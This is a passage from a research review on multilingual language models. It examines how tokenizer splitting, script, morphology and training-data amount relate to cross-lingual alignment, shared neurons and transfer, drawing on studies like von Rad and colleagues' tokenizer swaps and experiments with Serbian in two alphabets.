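*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, on finer differences in meaning in more than 275 languages. Each test has an English sentence, its translation, and a version of the English sentence with one change in meaning. For example, the model has to place the translation of "The doctor believes the treatment works" into Sursilvan, a variety of the Swiss language Romansh, closer to the original than to "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

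The researchers used the tokenizer of XLM-R, a multilingual model that several of the others build on, to count the tokens each language needed. Since the texts are translations of one another, this count is closer to a token premium than to fertility. Languages that needed more tokens tended to have lower accuracy on all three sets of texts, with correlations of −0.516, −0.708 and −0.786. The amount of training text in a language correlated about as strongly with accuracy, at 0.766 and 0.733 on the two sets where the researchers tested it.

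Only 8 of the 14 main models use XLM-R's tokenizer, but the accuracy figures are averages over all 14, so a high count doesn't always mean that the model being tested split the text heavily. Michail and colleagues treat the count as a sign of how well a language is covered, but note that it may also reflect morphology or script.

The six written varieties of Romansh allow a more controlled comparison because they are closely related and share a script. The paper reports a correlation of −0.986 between their token counts and accuracy. But the scores and median token counts it lists give a correlation of only about −0.7, and the counts range only from 58 to 65. Accuracy also tends to be lower for varieties with fewer speakers, so the varieties with the most tokens probably also have the least training text. *ALEE* measures only the finished vector, so it can't show whether concepts formed late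 or were weak throughout.

### How averaging can create a delay

Yoo and colleagues warn that averaging over tokens could explain part of their correlation. Averaging can also make a concept seem to form late.

Suppose a word is one token in English and its translation is four tokens in another language. The invented numbers below show how strongly a concept feature is active, where 1 is full strength. At the last token of the split word, the feature is exactly as strong as in the English word. It is much weaker at the three earlier tokens, where the model can only predict the word from its beginning and the context.

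| | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English word | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Split word, last token | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Split word, each earlier token | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Split word, average of all four | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

If researchers count a concept as formed when the feature reaches 0.4, it forms at Layer 2 both in the English word and at the last token of the split word. If they average over the split word's four tokens, it seems to form at Layer 8, and if they read only the first token, it never seems to form. The model processes the two words equally fast, and the differences come entirely from which tokens the researchers measure.

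A fixed threshold creates a similar error when a feature is weak. A feature that rises over the same layers as the English one but reaches only half the English feature's strength will cross the threshold later. Researchers can reduce this error by finding the layer where each feature reaches half of its own maximum. In the example, this moves the averaged result from Layer 8 to Layer 4, but a false delay of two layers remains.

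Reading the last token of each word is better than averaging, because Kaplan and colleagues found the rebuilt word there, as did Busigin and Pinter. Finding that token is harder in a language without spaces, because researchers first have to decide where each word ends. The last token of a sentence isn't a good substitute, because its vector also contains information about the rest of the sentence and the model's prediction of what comes next.

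The multilingual score of Harrasse and colleagues avoids averaging over tokens by counting a feature as active if it responds to any token in a text. But each text is 16 tokens long, which holds about ten English words but only eight Arabic ones, so a feature has fewer chances to respond in Arabic. This lowers the score only slightly. If Arabic were the only language with fewer words per text, a feature that responds equally often per word in all five languages would score 0.997 instead of 1.

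### Data, script and morphology

Even with perfect measurements, a correlation between fertility and feature sharing would not show that splitting weakens sharing, because the main causes of over-segmentation can also weaken it directly. The model learns less about a language with little training text. A language in a non-Latin script shares few written words with English, and in a language with rich morphology, each form of a word appears less often in the training data.

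Yoo and colleagues controlled for web share, but this removes only part of the problem. They had no access to Qwen3's training data, so they used each language's share of web pages as a substitute. This is probably a poor match for Chinese, since Qwen3's developer is Chinese and may have used more Chinese text than the web share suggests. Developers often train tokenizers on text similar to the model's, so fertility may reflect differences in the training data that web share misses. Fertility could then remain significant in the regression even if splitting had no effect of its own.

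In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) show that an apparent effect of language structure can come from how researchers measure data. They compared agglutinative languages such as Turkish, which tend to use a separate word part for each grammatical function, with fusional languages, which often combine several functions in one part. They used 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages, with matching numbers of training tokens. The models were worse at predicting text in agglutinative languages, even after Arnett and Bergen adjusted for model size, amount of data and language family (p = 0.02).

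Arnett and Bergen then tested three explanations for the gap. They found no evidence that it arose because tokenizers cut words in the wrong places, and some evidence that poorer tokenization contributed. The gap shrank most when they compared models whose training text had been scaled by the byte premium, which gives more text to languages that need more bytes for the same content. They conclude that differences in the amount of data explain the gap, and that no language is harder to learn because of its morphology.

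That conclusion may be too strong. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) points out that the gap in the scaled comparison had a p-value of 0.077, close to the usual 0.05 threshold, so a smaller gap may remain. It also argues that counts of characters, tokens and words are unreliable measures of the amount of text, because morphology and tokenization affect each count.

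These results also make it harder to interpret models trained on "equal" data. If a language has a token premium of 1.5, an equal number of training tokens contains two-thirds as much content. The tokenizer could then weaken the language's concept features by reducing the training content, rather than by leaving the model short of layers. If the shares in Harrasse and colleagues' balanced model are counted in tokens, it saw about 22 percent fewer Arabic words than English ones. But Arabic needs fewer words to say the same thing, so the loss of content was probably smaller.

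The effect of splitting may depend on the amount of training text. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 19 models 15,000 questions about dates and times in five languages and scored how badly each tokenizer broke up the dates. In Arabic and Hausa, which they class as low-resource, worse splitting predicted lower accuracy (regression coefficient −0.126). In English, German and Chinese, the coefficient was close to zero (0.009). Models may therefore learn to handle split dates if they see enough of them, but the study covers only two low-resource languages and its evidence is correlational.

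Their figures also show that splitting can't explain the whole difference between languages. Gemma 3's tokenizer split ordinary Hausa dates less badly than English ones (0.33 versus 0.44, where higher is worse). Yet Gemma 3 4B answered only 46 percent of the Hausa questions correctly, compared with 64 percent of the English ones. To isolate the effect of splitting, researchers have to change the tokenizer while keeping the languages and training text the same.

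## What changes inside a model when only the tokenizer changes?

The most direct way to find out what splitting does is to train models that differ only in their tokenizer. In the largest such experiment with measurements of the models' internals, a better tokenizer makes a sentence and its translation become similar in earlier layers, and more facts depend on the same neurons in both languages. But training on English doesn't help the other language any more than it does with the worse tokenizer.

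### Early tokenizer swaps

Researchers first swapped tokenizers to explain why mBERT, an early model for 104 languages, often did worse than models built for one language. Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020) found in *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* that mBERT's tokenizer split Arabic, Finnish, Korean, Russian and Turkish words into too many tokens, but most of the single-language models for these languages had also been trained on more text. To separate the two causes, they trained two new models on Wikipedia for each of Arabic, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean and Turkish, one with mBERT's tokenizer and one with a tokenizer made for that language. They also froze mBERT's layers and trained new embeddings for each tokenizer.

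The language's own tokenizer did better in 38 of 48 comparisons. The benefit was smallest in labelling parts of speech and largest in question answering, where the Indonesian model gave the exact answer to 73.1 percent of questions with its own tokenizer and 67.0 percent without it. mBERT with a new tokenizer also beat its original version on 20 of 24 combinations of language and task, but some of this gain came from the extra training. It scored higher than a version with the same extra training and the old tokenizer in only 15 cases, the same in four and lower in five.

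Rust and colleagues tested one language at a time, so their scores don't show whether a better tokenizer makes languages share more. Limisiewicz, Balhar and Mareček (2023), in *Tokenization Impacts Multilingual Language Modeling*, added a test across languages. They trained small models on six languages, and later on 20, with three or four different tokenizers, and measured vocabulary allocation in two ways. One was the average number of characters per token. The other, the average rank, sorts a language's tokens by frequency and averages their positions in the list:

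average rank = sum over all tokens of (rank of the token × its share of the text)

If a language used only two tokens, one for 75 percent of its text and the other for 25 percent, its average rank would be 1 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.25. A language that uses thousands of different tokens has a much higher average rank.

Longer tokens correlated with better scores for labelling parts of speech (0.72) and grammatical relations (0.68). But neither measure correlated more than weakly with how often the models matched a sentence to its translation (0.08 to 0.24). However, Limisiewicz and colleagues compared sentences only at the model's output, where any effect on earlier layers could have disappeared.

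### 39 models and seven tokenizers

von Rad and colleagues measured every layer. They trained 23 models on a single language and 16 on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese in equal parts. All the text is from the web and went through the same quality filter. Each model has 1.09 billion parameters, 16 layers and rotary position encoding, and trained on up to 30 billion tokens.

Every vocabulary has 65,536 entries, so the embedding table is always the same size, but the number of languages sharing those entries varies. The researchers trained Unigram tokenizers on 419, 20 and five languages, plus a separate tokenizer for each of the four language pairs. The 419-language tokenizer is modeled on one that Longpre and colleagues used in an earlier study of cross-lingual transfer, and it has few entries for any one language. For the five-language tokenizer, the researchers adjusted the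 amount of text in each language by its byte premium, so that each language contributed about the same content.

### How MEXA measures alignment

To measure representation alignment in each layer, the researchers used a form of translation retrieval from Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*. Raw cosine similarity can be misleading because a model's vectors may all point in similar directions, which makes unrelated sentences look almost as close as translations. MEXA therefore uses the similarities only to rank the candidates. For *n* sentences and their translations, the score at layer *l* is:

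MEXA(*l*) = (number of sentences *i* for which *c*ᵢᵢ is greater than every *c*ᵢⱼ and *c*ⱼᵢ) ÷ *n*

Here *c*ᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between sentence *i* in one language and sentence *j* in the other, and *j* runs over all sentences except *i*. A translation pair counts only if each sentence is more similar to its translation than to any other sentence in the other language. The similarities below are invented.

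| | English 1 | English 2 | English 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German 1 | **0.90** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| German 2 | 0.84 | **0.88** | 0.89 |
| German 3 | 0.70 | 0.72 | **0.91** |

The first and third pairs succeed. The second fails despite its similarity of 0.88, because the second German sentence is closer to the third English one. The score is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. With 100 sentences and random similarities, a pair would succeed about 0.5 percent of the time.

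MEXA represents each sentence as a single vector, the weighted average of its token vectors. Token *t* in a sentence of *T* tokens has the weight *t* ÷ (1 + 2 + … + *T*), so the weights in a four-token sentence are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens get more weight because their vectors contain information from more of the sentence.

Across nine models, Kargaran and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.90 between a language's MEXA score and the model's accuracy on multiple-choice tests in that language. MEXA is therefore good at identifying the languages that a model handles well. But more training text in a language probably raises both, so the correlation doesn't show that higher alignment causes higher accuracy.

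### Alignment in earlier layers

Alignment generally increased as fewer languages shared the vocabulary, mostly in Layers 0 to 8. English and German first reached a MEXA score of 0.90 at Layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer, Layer 12 with the 20-language one, Layer 11 with the five-language one and Layer 10 with the two-language one. By Layer 9, alignment was already high with both the 419-language and the five-language tokenizer, and it stayed high until the last layer, where it fell as the models shifted to language-specific output. This may be why Limisiewicz and colleagues found no effect at the output.

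The benefit appeared after 2 to 5 billion tokens of training and lasted until the end, but it was more consistent in some languages than in others. French alignment hardly changed between the 20-language and five-language tokenizers, and Chinese alignment fell from the five-language tokenizer to the two-language one. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that Chinese needs relatively few characters, so once the vocabulary includes those, further entries are combinations of characters that add little.

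Answers to factual questions also appeared in earlier layers with the five-language tokenizer. The researchers used the logit lens to read the next word predicted at each layer after "The capital of France is:" in each language. The early layers gave unrelated words such as "Human" or "Yes", and "Paris" emerged in an earlier layer than with the 419-language tokenizer. On a larger set of facts and on translations, the five-language models generally reached their final output token about 0.2 to 2 layers sooner.

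This second result depends partly on what the models have to output. The logit lens can detect only single tokens, and a tokenizer with more entries for a language keeps more of its answers whole. Predicting the token "Paris" is a different task from predicting the first fragment of a split name, which may also begin many other words. The answer could therefore become readable in an earlier layer even if both models recalled the fact in the same layer.

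### Facts that share neurons

A model can align sentences well across two languages and still store its factual knowledge for each language in separate parts. To check for this, von Rad and colleagues used facts that a model answered correctly in both languages, leaving out answers spelled the same in both, such as "Paris". For each fact and language, they found the 100 MLP neurons that contributed most to the correct answer. They then switched off the neurons found for one language and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell in the other.

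Switching off important neurons does some damage to recall of any fact, so the researchers subtracted the damage from switching off neurons for a different fact. They called the result the causal ablation transfer rate (CTR):

CTR = (*d*(cross) − *b*(cross)) ÷ (*d*(own) − *b*(own))

In the formula, *d*(own) is the drop in the answer's log-probability when the neurons come from the same language, and *d*(cross) is the drop when they come from the other language. The two *b* terms are the corresponding drops when the neurons are for a different fact. Suppose the German neurons for a fact lower the German answer's log-probability by 7, the English ones lower it by 5, and neurons for a different fact lower it by 4, whichever language they come from. The CTR is then (5 − 4) ÷ (7 − 4), or 0.33, so a third of the fact-specific damage carries over.

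Neurons for a different fact lowered the answer's log-probability by 3 to 7 units, while 100 random neurons lowered it by at most 0.02. Without the baseline subtraction, general damage to factual recall would have looked like sharing between languages.

Replacing the 419-language tokenizer with the two-language one raised the CTR from 0.34 to 0.56 for French, from 0.10 to 0.33 for Arabic and from 0.51 to 0.61 for German. Chinese showed little systematic change. Arabic gained about as much as French, but its highest CTR was only about the same as the lowest for French.

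A higher CTR doesn't always mean that the other language's neurons do more damage. In German, both kinds of damage shrank as the tokenizer improved, but the CTR rose because the damage within German fell faster. A count of the neurons gives some independent support. The five-language tokenizer increased the fact-specific overlap between the two languages' neuron sets by 0.025 for German, 0.031 for French and 0.047 for Arabic, on a scale from 0 to 1, but by only 0.001 for Chinese.

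### Did concepts form earlier?

The alignment results look like the delay that the layer-budget argument predicts. With a worse tokenizer, English and German reach the same level of alignment three layers later, or 19 percent of the depth of a 16-layer model. A delay of this size is plausible, since Busigin and Pinter found that a three-piece word needs two more layers than a two-piece word in Pythia 1B, which also has 16 layers and rotary encoding.

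But the benefit already appears at Layer 0. In Llama-2 7B, no information from a word's first piece had reached the last piece by then, so the model hadn't begun to rebuild the word. If these smaller models behave the same way, the difference at Layer 0 must come from better initial representations rather than faster rebuilding, for example because more words are single tokens with their own embeddings. This is still compatible with a layer budget, since a single-token word needs no rebuilding. The alignment curve starts higher, though, and may also shift to earlier layers. A curve that starts higher will cross 0.90 at an earlier layer even if it rises no faster.

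Averaging over tokens can create a false delay, which may add to the effect. MEXA weights later tokens in a sentence more heavily, but it doesn't favour the last token of each word, so a worse tokenizer still puts more incomplete pieces into the average.

MEXA scores also stop being informative once almost every sentence is matched to its translation, because they can't show whether the model represents the meaning equally well with both tokenizers. The small differences in later layers could therefore mean that the model represents concepts about equally well with either tokenizer by that point, or that the test had become too easy. A test of finer differences in meaning, such as *ALEE*, would be harder to saturate.

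Because the checkpoints (saved copies of the models) are public, researchers could check the words that two tokenizers both keep whole. If those words also align sooner in the model with the better tokenizer, the cause can't be faster rebuilding of the words themselves, which were never split, but it might be faster rebuilding of the words around them.

The number and quality of tokens also change together. A vocabulary with more room for Arabic splits Arabic words into fewer tokens, and those tokens are more likely to be whole words or meaningful parts of words. The Arabic results of Harrasse and colleagues suggest that quality could matter more, but von Rad and colleagues can't separate the two effects. Doing so would require splitting the same language in different ways, which other researchers have done.

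A better tokenizer fits more text into the same number of tokens. The five-language models were trained on 20 to 48 percent more text than the 419-language ones, depending on the language, and predicted text better. To test whether the extra text explains that improvement, the researchers compared single-language models after training on equal amounts of text. About four-fifths of the improvement remained in both English and Arabic.

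To control for checkpoint quality when analyzing alignment and shared neurons, they fitted a statistical model to 80 bilingual checkpoints from different stages of training. It predicts each result from vocabulary allocation and a measure of quality, such as accuracy on factual questions. With this control, the estimated effect of vocabulary allocation on alignment fell from 0.33 to between 0.24 and 0.26, so about three-quarters remained. The effect on the CTR fell from 0.116 to between 0.055 and 0.077, so about half to two-thirds remained.

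All these estimates were clearly above zero, so better model quality alone probably doesn't explain the results. But a checkpoint with a good tokenizer reaches a given quality after less training, which leaves less time for alignment to develop. The researchers therefore think their estimates may be too low, and they treat the analysis as a robustness check, not as proof.

They also trained each configuration only once, so a difference between two individual models could come from the random starting weights. The general pattern is more reliable because it appears in several language pairs. However, all five languages have plenty of text, and every pair includes English. The results don't show what would happen between two languages other than English, in a model trained on many languages, or in a language like Odia, with both little text and very many tokens per word.

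### Transfer stays the same

If languages share more representations and more neurons, we might expect each to learn more from the other. von Rad and colleagues measured this by comparing a bilingual model with a single-language model that had seen the same number of tokens in the language they were testing:

transfer = (single-language loss − bilingual loss) ÷ single-language loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts new text. Loss per token, the usual measure, isn't comparable when tokenizers cut the text differently, so the comparison uses bits per byte (BPB), which divides the total loss by the length of the original text in bytes. If the single-language model scores 0.800 BPB and the bilingual one 0.804, the transfer is −0.5 percent, meaning that adding the other language made predictions slightly worse.

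The table shows average transfer over the four pairs, after about 11 billion tokens in the tested language.

| Languages in the tokenizer | English–German alignment reaches 0.90 | Transfer from English | Transfer into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 419 | Layer 13 | −0.19% | −2.76% |
| 20 | Layer 12 | −0.69% | −3.08% |
| 5 | Layer 11 | −0.68% | −2.43% |
| 2 | Layer 10 | −0.65% | −2.29% |

Alignment improved with every change of tokenizer, but transfer from English did not. Transfer from English was slightly higher with the worst tokenizer, though this difference is well within the uncertainty (p = 0.42). Transfer into English was somewhat better with the tokenizers trained on two and five languages than with the others. This difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.07), but a small benefit remains possible.

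The language pair mattered more than the tokenizer. French gained most from English, German neither gained nor lost much, and Arabic and Chinese did worse with English than without it. This order held for all four kinds of tokenizer. von Rad and colleagues conclude that the weaker transfer between scripts is not a side effect of unfair tokenizers. With only two pairs in each group, they can't say whether the script itself weakens transfer, because Arabic and Chinese differ from English in many other ways. Experiments that write the same language in another script can test that more directly.

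"No change" here means a change of no more than about half a percentage point. The comparison could also miss a small benefit, because a model with a better tokenizer has been trained on more text at 11 billion tokens. Transfer generally fell during training, so these models may have been further along that decline. The effect of the extra text is probably small, since the curves had mostly levelled off by 8 to 10 billion tokens.

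The transfer score also doesn't measure how good the models are. If a better tokenizer helps the single-language and bilingual models equally, both improve but the transfer score stays the same. On seven sets of test questions, the five-language tokenizer raised German accuracy by 5.2 points on average and English accuracy by 2.3 points compared with the 419-language one.

### Why alignment need not bring transfer

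*mOthello* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2024) had already found alignment without transfer in a much simpler setting. They trained eight-layer transformers to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Each artificial "language" has its own tokens for the squares, so two languages can describe the same game in entirely different symbols. To measure alignment, they trained a classifier to reconstruct the board from the model's vectors in one language, then used it on the model's vectors in the other.

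The classifier got 53 percent of the squares right in the second language when the languages shared no tokens, and 97 percent when they shared four. With the four shared tokens, the models therefore represented the board in almost the same way whichever language described the game.

For the transfer test, the researchers first trained models only on games that began with the same three moves, which left room for improvement. They then fine-tuned these models on games with any opening, but in one language only. The other language didn't benefit, even when the two were closely aligned, unless the model had been trained to predict moves in a single set of output tokens for both languages.

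I think the most likely explanation is that a shared board representation handles only part of the task. The model must also turn the board into a particular language's tokens, and practice in one language won't necessarily improve that step in the other. Von Rad and colleagues' bilingual models have a similar problem, because they must produce different words in each language. But a real language is much harder to produce than a list of Othello moves, and the artificial languages have fewer than 180 tokens each.

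The game also provides a small test of splitting, because each move in one of the artificial languages consists of one to three tokens. With two shared tokens, the alignment between this language and an unsplit one was 0.73, compared with 0.97 between two unsplit languages. With four shared tokens, it also reached 0.97. So splitting can make alignment harder even when both languages describe the same games, although two shared tokens may also cover less of a split language.

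Other researchers have found that alignment and transfer go together, but they used a different kind of transfer. They fine-tuned a model on a task in English and tested it on the same task in another language. Gaschi, Cerda and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers*, measured how much accuracy was lost:

transfer = (score in the other language − score in English) ÷ score in English

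The study covered four multilingual models, five languages and three tasks, with five runs of each combination. Transfer was better where alignment was higher, but the strength of the correlation depended on how alignment was measured. When a word's translation had to be closer to it than any other word in either language, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.86, using the last layer before fine-tuning. When the translation had to be closer only than other words in its own language, they were 0.51 to 0.69. MEXA is a test of this second, easier kind, so it may miss some of the alignment that matters for transfer. *First Align, then Predict* (2021) reports similar correlations for mBERT, from 0.47 for recognising names to 0.76 for analysing sentence structure.

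These correlations are across different languages and models. French may have both better alignment and better transfer than Arabic because it is closer to English. Von Rad and colleagues changed alignment within each language pair, which holds the similarity between the languages fixed, and found that transfer didn't change accordingly.

Gaschi and colleagues also changed alignment directly, by training models to give words and their translations similar vectors. In a small version of mBERT, this raised accuracy at labelling Arabic parts of speech by 15.8 points. The extra training helped most with small models and with languages distant from English, and did little in other cases.

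Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, studied why the benefit is so unreliable. They trained XLM-R further on one of four language pairs, such as German and English or Korean and Kazakh, then fine-tuned it on English tasks and tested it in nine languages. Alignment generally improved, but when they fine-tuned the whole model, average accuracy rose or fell by only a few points.

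The researchers compared the gradients of alignment training and task training, which are the directions in which each would change the model's weights. For labelling parts of speech, the gradients were often nearly at right angles or partly opposed, so the changes that improved alignment barely helped performance on the task or reduced it. For sorting whole sentences by topic, the gradients pointed in more similar directions. When they trained only a final layer for this task and left the rest of the aligned model unchanged, accuracy rose by up to 15 points.

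This could help explain the results with different tokenizers. MEXA compares whole sentences, while a language model learns to predict one token at a time, so higher MEXA scores may reflect changes that do little to improve prediction. This explanation is tentative because XLM-R is a different type of model and Veitsman and colleagues didn't study tokenization.

Von Rad and colleagues tested whether English training text improves prediction in another language, but not whether a better tokenizer helps skills learned from English examples carry over. They did calculate transfer from benchmark accuracy, but only for the 419-language tokenizer. A better tokenizer might still improve the transfer of skills, which Gaschi and colleagues studied.

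### Which languages depend most on the tokenizer

It is hard to tell from five well-resourced languages which kinds of language have most to gain. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) covers 31 languages. The researchers trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers, which differed in their algorithm, pre-tokenization, text encoding and training data. The models in the main comparison have 1.27 billion parameters and were trained on the same mixture of text for the same number of tokens. The researchers measured how well the models predict text in each language, in BPB, but didn't look at layers or features.

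Changing the tokenizer affected the results for every language more than changing the random seed did. The effect tended to be larger for languages with less training text (correlation −0.52 between a language's share of the text and the spread of its results). Chinese was the main exception, with the sixth-largest share of the text but the largest spread. On an alternative measure, Bengali and Tamil, the two languages with the least text, varied more than Chinese.

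No single tokenizer was best for all languages, and 16 of the 54 were best for at least one. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training text made the model worse at that language in all 31 cases, most of all for Chinese (by 0.264 bits per byte) and Korean (by 0.088). Adding languages did little harm to those already included. Switching from a tokenizer trained on six languages to one trained on all 31 improved results for 30 languages, and results for English changed by less than they do from one random seed to another.

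Giving low-resource languages a larger part of the vocabulary does not always help them further. When Meister and colleagues gave most of the tokenizer's training text to the languages with the least text in the model's training data, results got worse for most of those languages. Tamil received the largest share and had the largest loss, 0.267 BPB. Giving 30 of the languages equal shares also made results worse, on average, for the 15 it was meant to help.

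The researchers suspect that the models had too little text to learn good embeddings for the additional tokens. Repetition seems to have been part of the problem. The models had read their training text two or three times, and when the researchers used a larger collection without repeats, Tamil still got worse, but only by 0.14 BPB, and the losses were no longer concentrated in the languages with the least text.

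This seems to contradict von Rad and colleagues, who found that a larger share of the vocabulary improved prediction in every pair. The results probably differ because of how much text each language had. In their bilingual models, German or Arabic supplied about 15 billion tokens. In Meister and colleagues' mixture, 30 languages shared about a third of 9.2 billion tokens, roughly 100 million each on average and less for Tamil.

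In the 54-tokenizer comparison, higher fertility within a language also tended to go with worse predictions. This link weakened when the researchers adjusted for how much text each model had read, as expected if longer sequences do harm partly by leaving room for less text. Lower fertility isn't always an improvement, as the Tamil result shows. A new token for a whole Tamil word saves the model from rebuilding the word from smaller pieces, but the model has to learn the token's meaning from the few places where that word occurs, while the pieces also occur in many other words.

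## What happens when the same language is spelled or split differently?

Experiments that change only how a language is spelled or split into tokens suggest that different tokens alone don't stop a model from sharing concepts. Large models activate many of the same features for a sentence written in two alphabets, even though the words in the two versions have no tokens in common. Splitting the same text into more tokens lowers accuracy, more in some languages than in others, but most of these tests measure a model's answers, not its concept features.

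### Serbian in two alphabets

Serbian speakers write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed mapping converts one into the other without changing the words. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) uses this to change a sentence's script and tokens but not its meaning. The study has 30 sets of sentences, each with an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Google Translate produced the Cyrillic versions from English, and a conversion program produced the Latin ones.

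Karne tested five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and used Gemma Scope 2, Google's set of sparse autoencoders for these models, to find which of 65,536 features were active at the last token of each sentence. Overlap is the number of features active in both sentences divided by the number active in at least one, the same measure Anthropic used for translated paragraphs. An overlap of 0.58 means that two sentences with 100 active features each share about 73.

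The same sentence in the two alphabets had an average overlap of 0.58 across models and layers. An original in one alphabet and its paraphrase in the other overlapped by 0.47, and unrelated sentences in the two alphabets by 0.28. Karne takes the 0.47 as evidence against memorisation, because a model could have memorised some sentences in both alphabets but is unlikely to have seen many originals next to a paraphrase in the other alphabet.

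Karne also concludes that changing the alphabet alters the features less than rephrasing the sentence does, but the results support this only for the larger models.

| Feature overlap | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, two alphabets | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase, same alphabet | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated sentences, two alphabets | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

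In the smallest model, the same sentence in two alphabets overlapped only 0.08 more than unrelated sentences, so most of the overlap had little to do with meaning. In the largest model, the difference was 0.44. Unrelated Serbian sentences overlapped by about 0.21 in that model whether or not they were in the same alphabet, so few of the features at the last token can be specific to an alphabet. But the same sentence in two alphabets overlapped by 0.65 rather than 1, so spelling still makes some difference.

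Sentences had almost the same number of tokens in both alphabets, with an average difference of one or two. The difference in token count had no meaningful correlation with feature overlap (0.055). This rules out only a large effect of the small differences in this sample, although Karne says it rules out tokenization as an explanation. The study tests the effect of changing the tokens and the script, but it can't show what would happen if Cyrillic needed three times as many tokens as Latin.

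Serbian is also a favourable case for finding overlap, because both alphabets are in everyday use and the models have probably been trained on plenty of text in each. A language whose speakers rarely use a second script might give a lower overlap. The averages combine three or four layers per model, so they don't show how early the shared features appear. Karne didn't intervene on the features, so it is unclear whether the models use them in the same way for both alphabets.

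### Features that mark the script

A larger study of scripts seems to contradict the Serbian results. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) romanised text from several non-Latin scripts, converting it into Latin letters. They then looked for neurons and sparse features that respond mainly to one language. In Llama 3.2 1B, the sets for the native-script and romanised versions of a language typically overlapped by less than 0.3. Romanised text shared almost none of these units with English.

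The separation lasted through the model. Neuron overlap peaked at about 0.3 around Layer 9, and sparse-feature overlap stayed low throughout. Models with 8 and 9 billion parameters showed the same pattern, although they could translate romanised text fairly well.

The two studies counted different features. Verma and colleagues measured how often each unit was active in each language and kept only those active mainly in a few languages. This would exclude a feature for "flower" that responds in Hindi, romanised Hindi and English, even though it is the kind of concept feature that languages might share. Karne counted every active feature. A model could therefore have separate units that identify each script and still use the same concept features for both scripts.

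An intervention by Verma and colleagues fits this explanation. In Llama 3.2 1B, they replaced the activity of the neurons specific to Hindi in its native script with those neurons' average activity on English text. The model then began to write fluent English. This suggests that the neurons help determine the output language, which is different from representing a concept.

Script may not be the only cause of the separation. The researchers romanised Hindi once with marks such as the one in "ā" and once without them. Both versions use Latin letters, yet they activated largely separate units. Removing the marks changes both the spelling and the tokens, so either could be responsible.

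### Romanised words inside the model

Some models seem to form a word in Latin letters before producing it in another script. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to Llama-2 7B while it translated the French "porte" (door) into Hindi. In layers 20 to 29, pieces of the romanised Hindi word "darwaza" appeared before pieces of the word in Devanagari. The paper calls this latent romanisation.

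They also measured how often latent romanisation occurs in the last ten layers of Gemma 2 9B, counting a romanised piece if its probability exceeded 0.1. It occurred in six of the seven languages they measured, with Chinese the exception. At a word's first token, the rate in any layer was no higher than about 1 percent in most languages, but at the last token it was as high as 20 percent.

Because the romanised pieces appear so late, they probably belong to the phase in which the model turns a concept into a word. They don't show that the model romanises its input to understand it. To study how the model processes input, Saji and colleagues used activation patching. They took the vectors at the last token of a word in one prompt and inserted them into a prompt that asked for the Italian translation of a different word. They then measured how likely the model was to produce the inserted concept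 in Italian.

The probabilities were almost the same whether the inserted word came from native-script or romanised text, for Hindi alone and on average across several Indian languages. Unlike feature overlap, this is causal evidence that the model can get the same concept from two spellings with different tokens. It doesn't show whether the concept forms equally early for both spellings, because the researchers replaced the vectors at the chosen layer and all later ones.

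They did find that when Gemma 2 translated from French into romanised Malayalam or Tamil, the right output word became visible one or two layers earlier than in the native script. This could mean that producing a non-Latin script takes extra layers, which would leave fewer for concepts. But the measure counts any token that begins the right word, and a short Latin token can begin many words, which may explain part of the difference.

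Saji and colleagues suggest that latent romanisation may help models deal with high fertility in the output language, since romanisation becomes more common towards the end of a word. They haven't tested this. The pattern could also arise because the end of a word is easier to predict, so the model may settle on it in an earlier layer. The idea would be hard to test on the most heavily split languages, because the logit lens gives unreadable results when a token holds only part of a character.

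In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine which script it writes in. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the same Hindi prompts in Devanagari and in Latin letters, and copied the outputs of individual attention heads from one run into the other. Copying five of the model's 1,024 heads from the Devanagari run at every generated token switched the output from Latin letters to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. Copying them only at the first token worked on 36 percent of prompts, and copying five random heads never worked.

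All five heads are in layers 20 to 30 of the 32-layer model. Heads that the researchers found using Hindi or Arabic also switched the script in most of the other languages they tested, including Russian, Urdu and Greek. Switching from a native script to Latin was less reliable, and many heads each contributed a little to Latin output. Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that Latin is the models' default script. When they turned off the ten most important heads, a fifth of the answers to native-script prompts changed to Latin letters.

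These results suggest that script may affect models separately from the number of tokens. A model could form normal concept features for a language in its middle layers and still have more trouble producing that language, because writing its script depends on a few attention heads in late layers. This could also contribute to the weaker transfer between scripts that von Rad and colleagues found even with fair tokenizers. But romanisation changes the tokens as well as the letters, so the experiments don't fully separate the effects of script and tokenization.

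### One text with three times as many tokens

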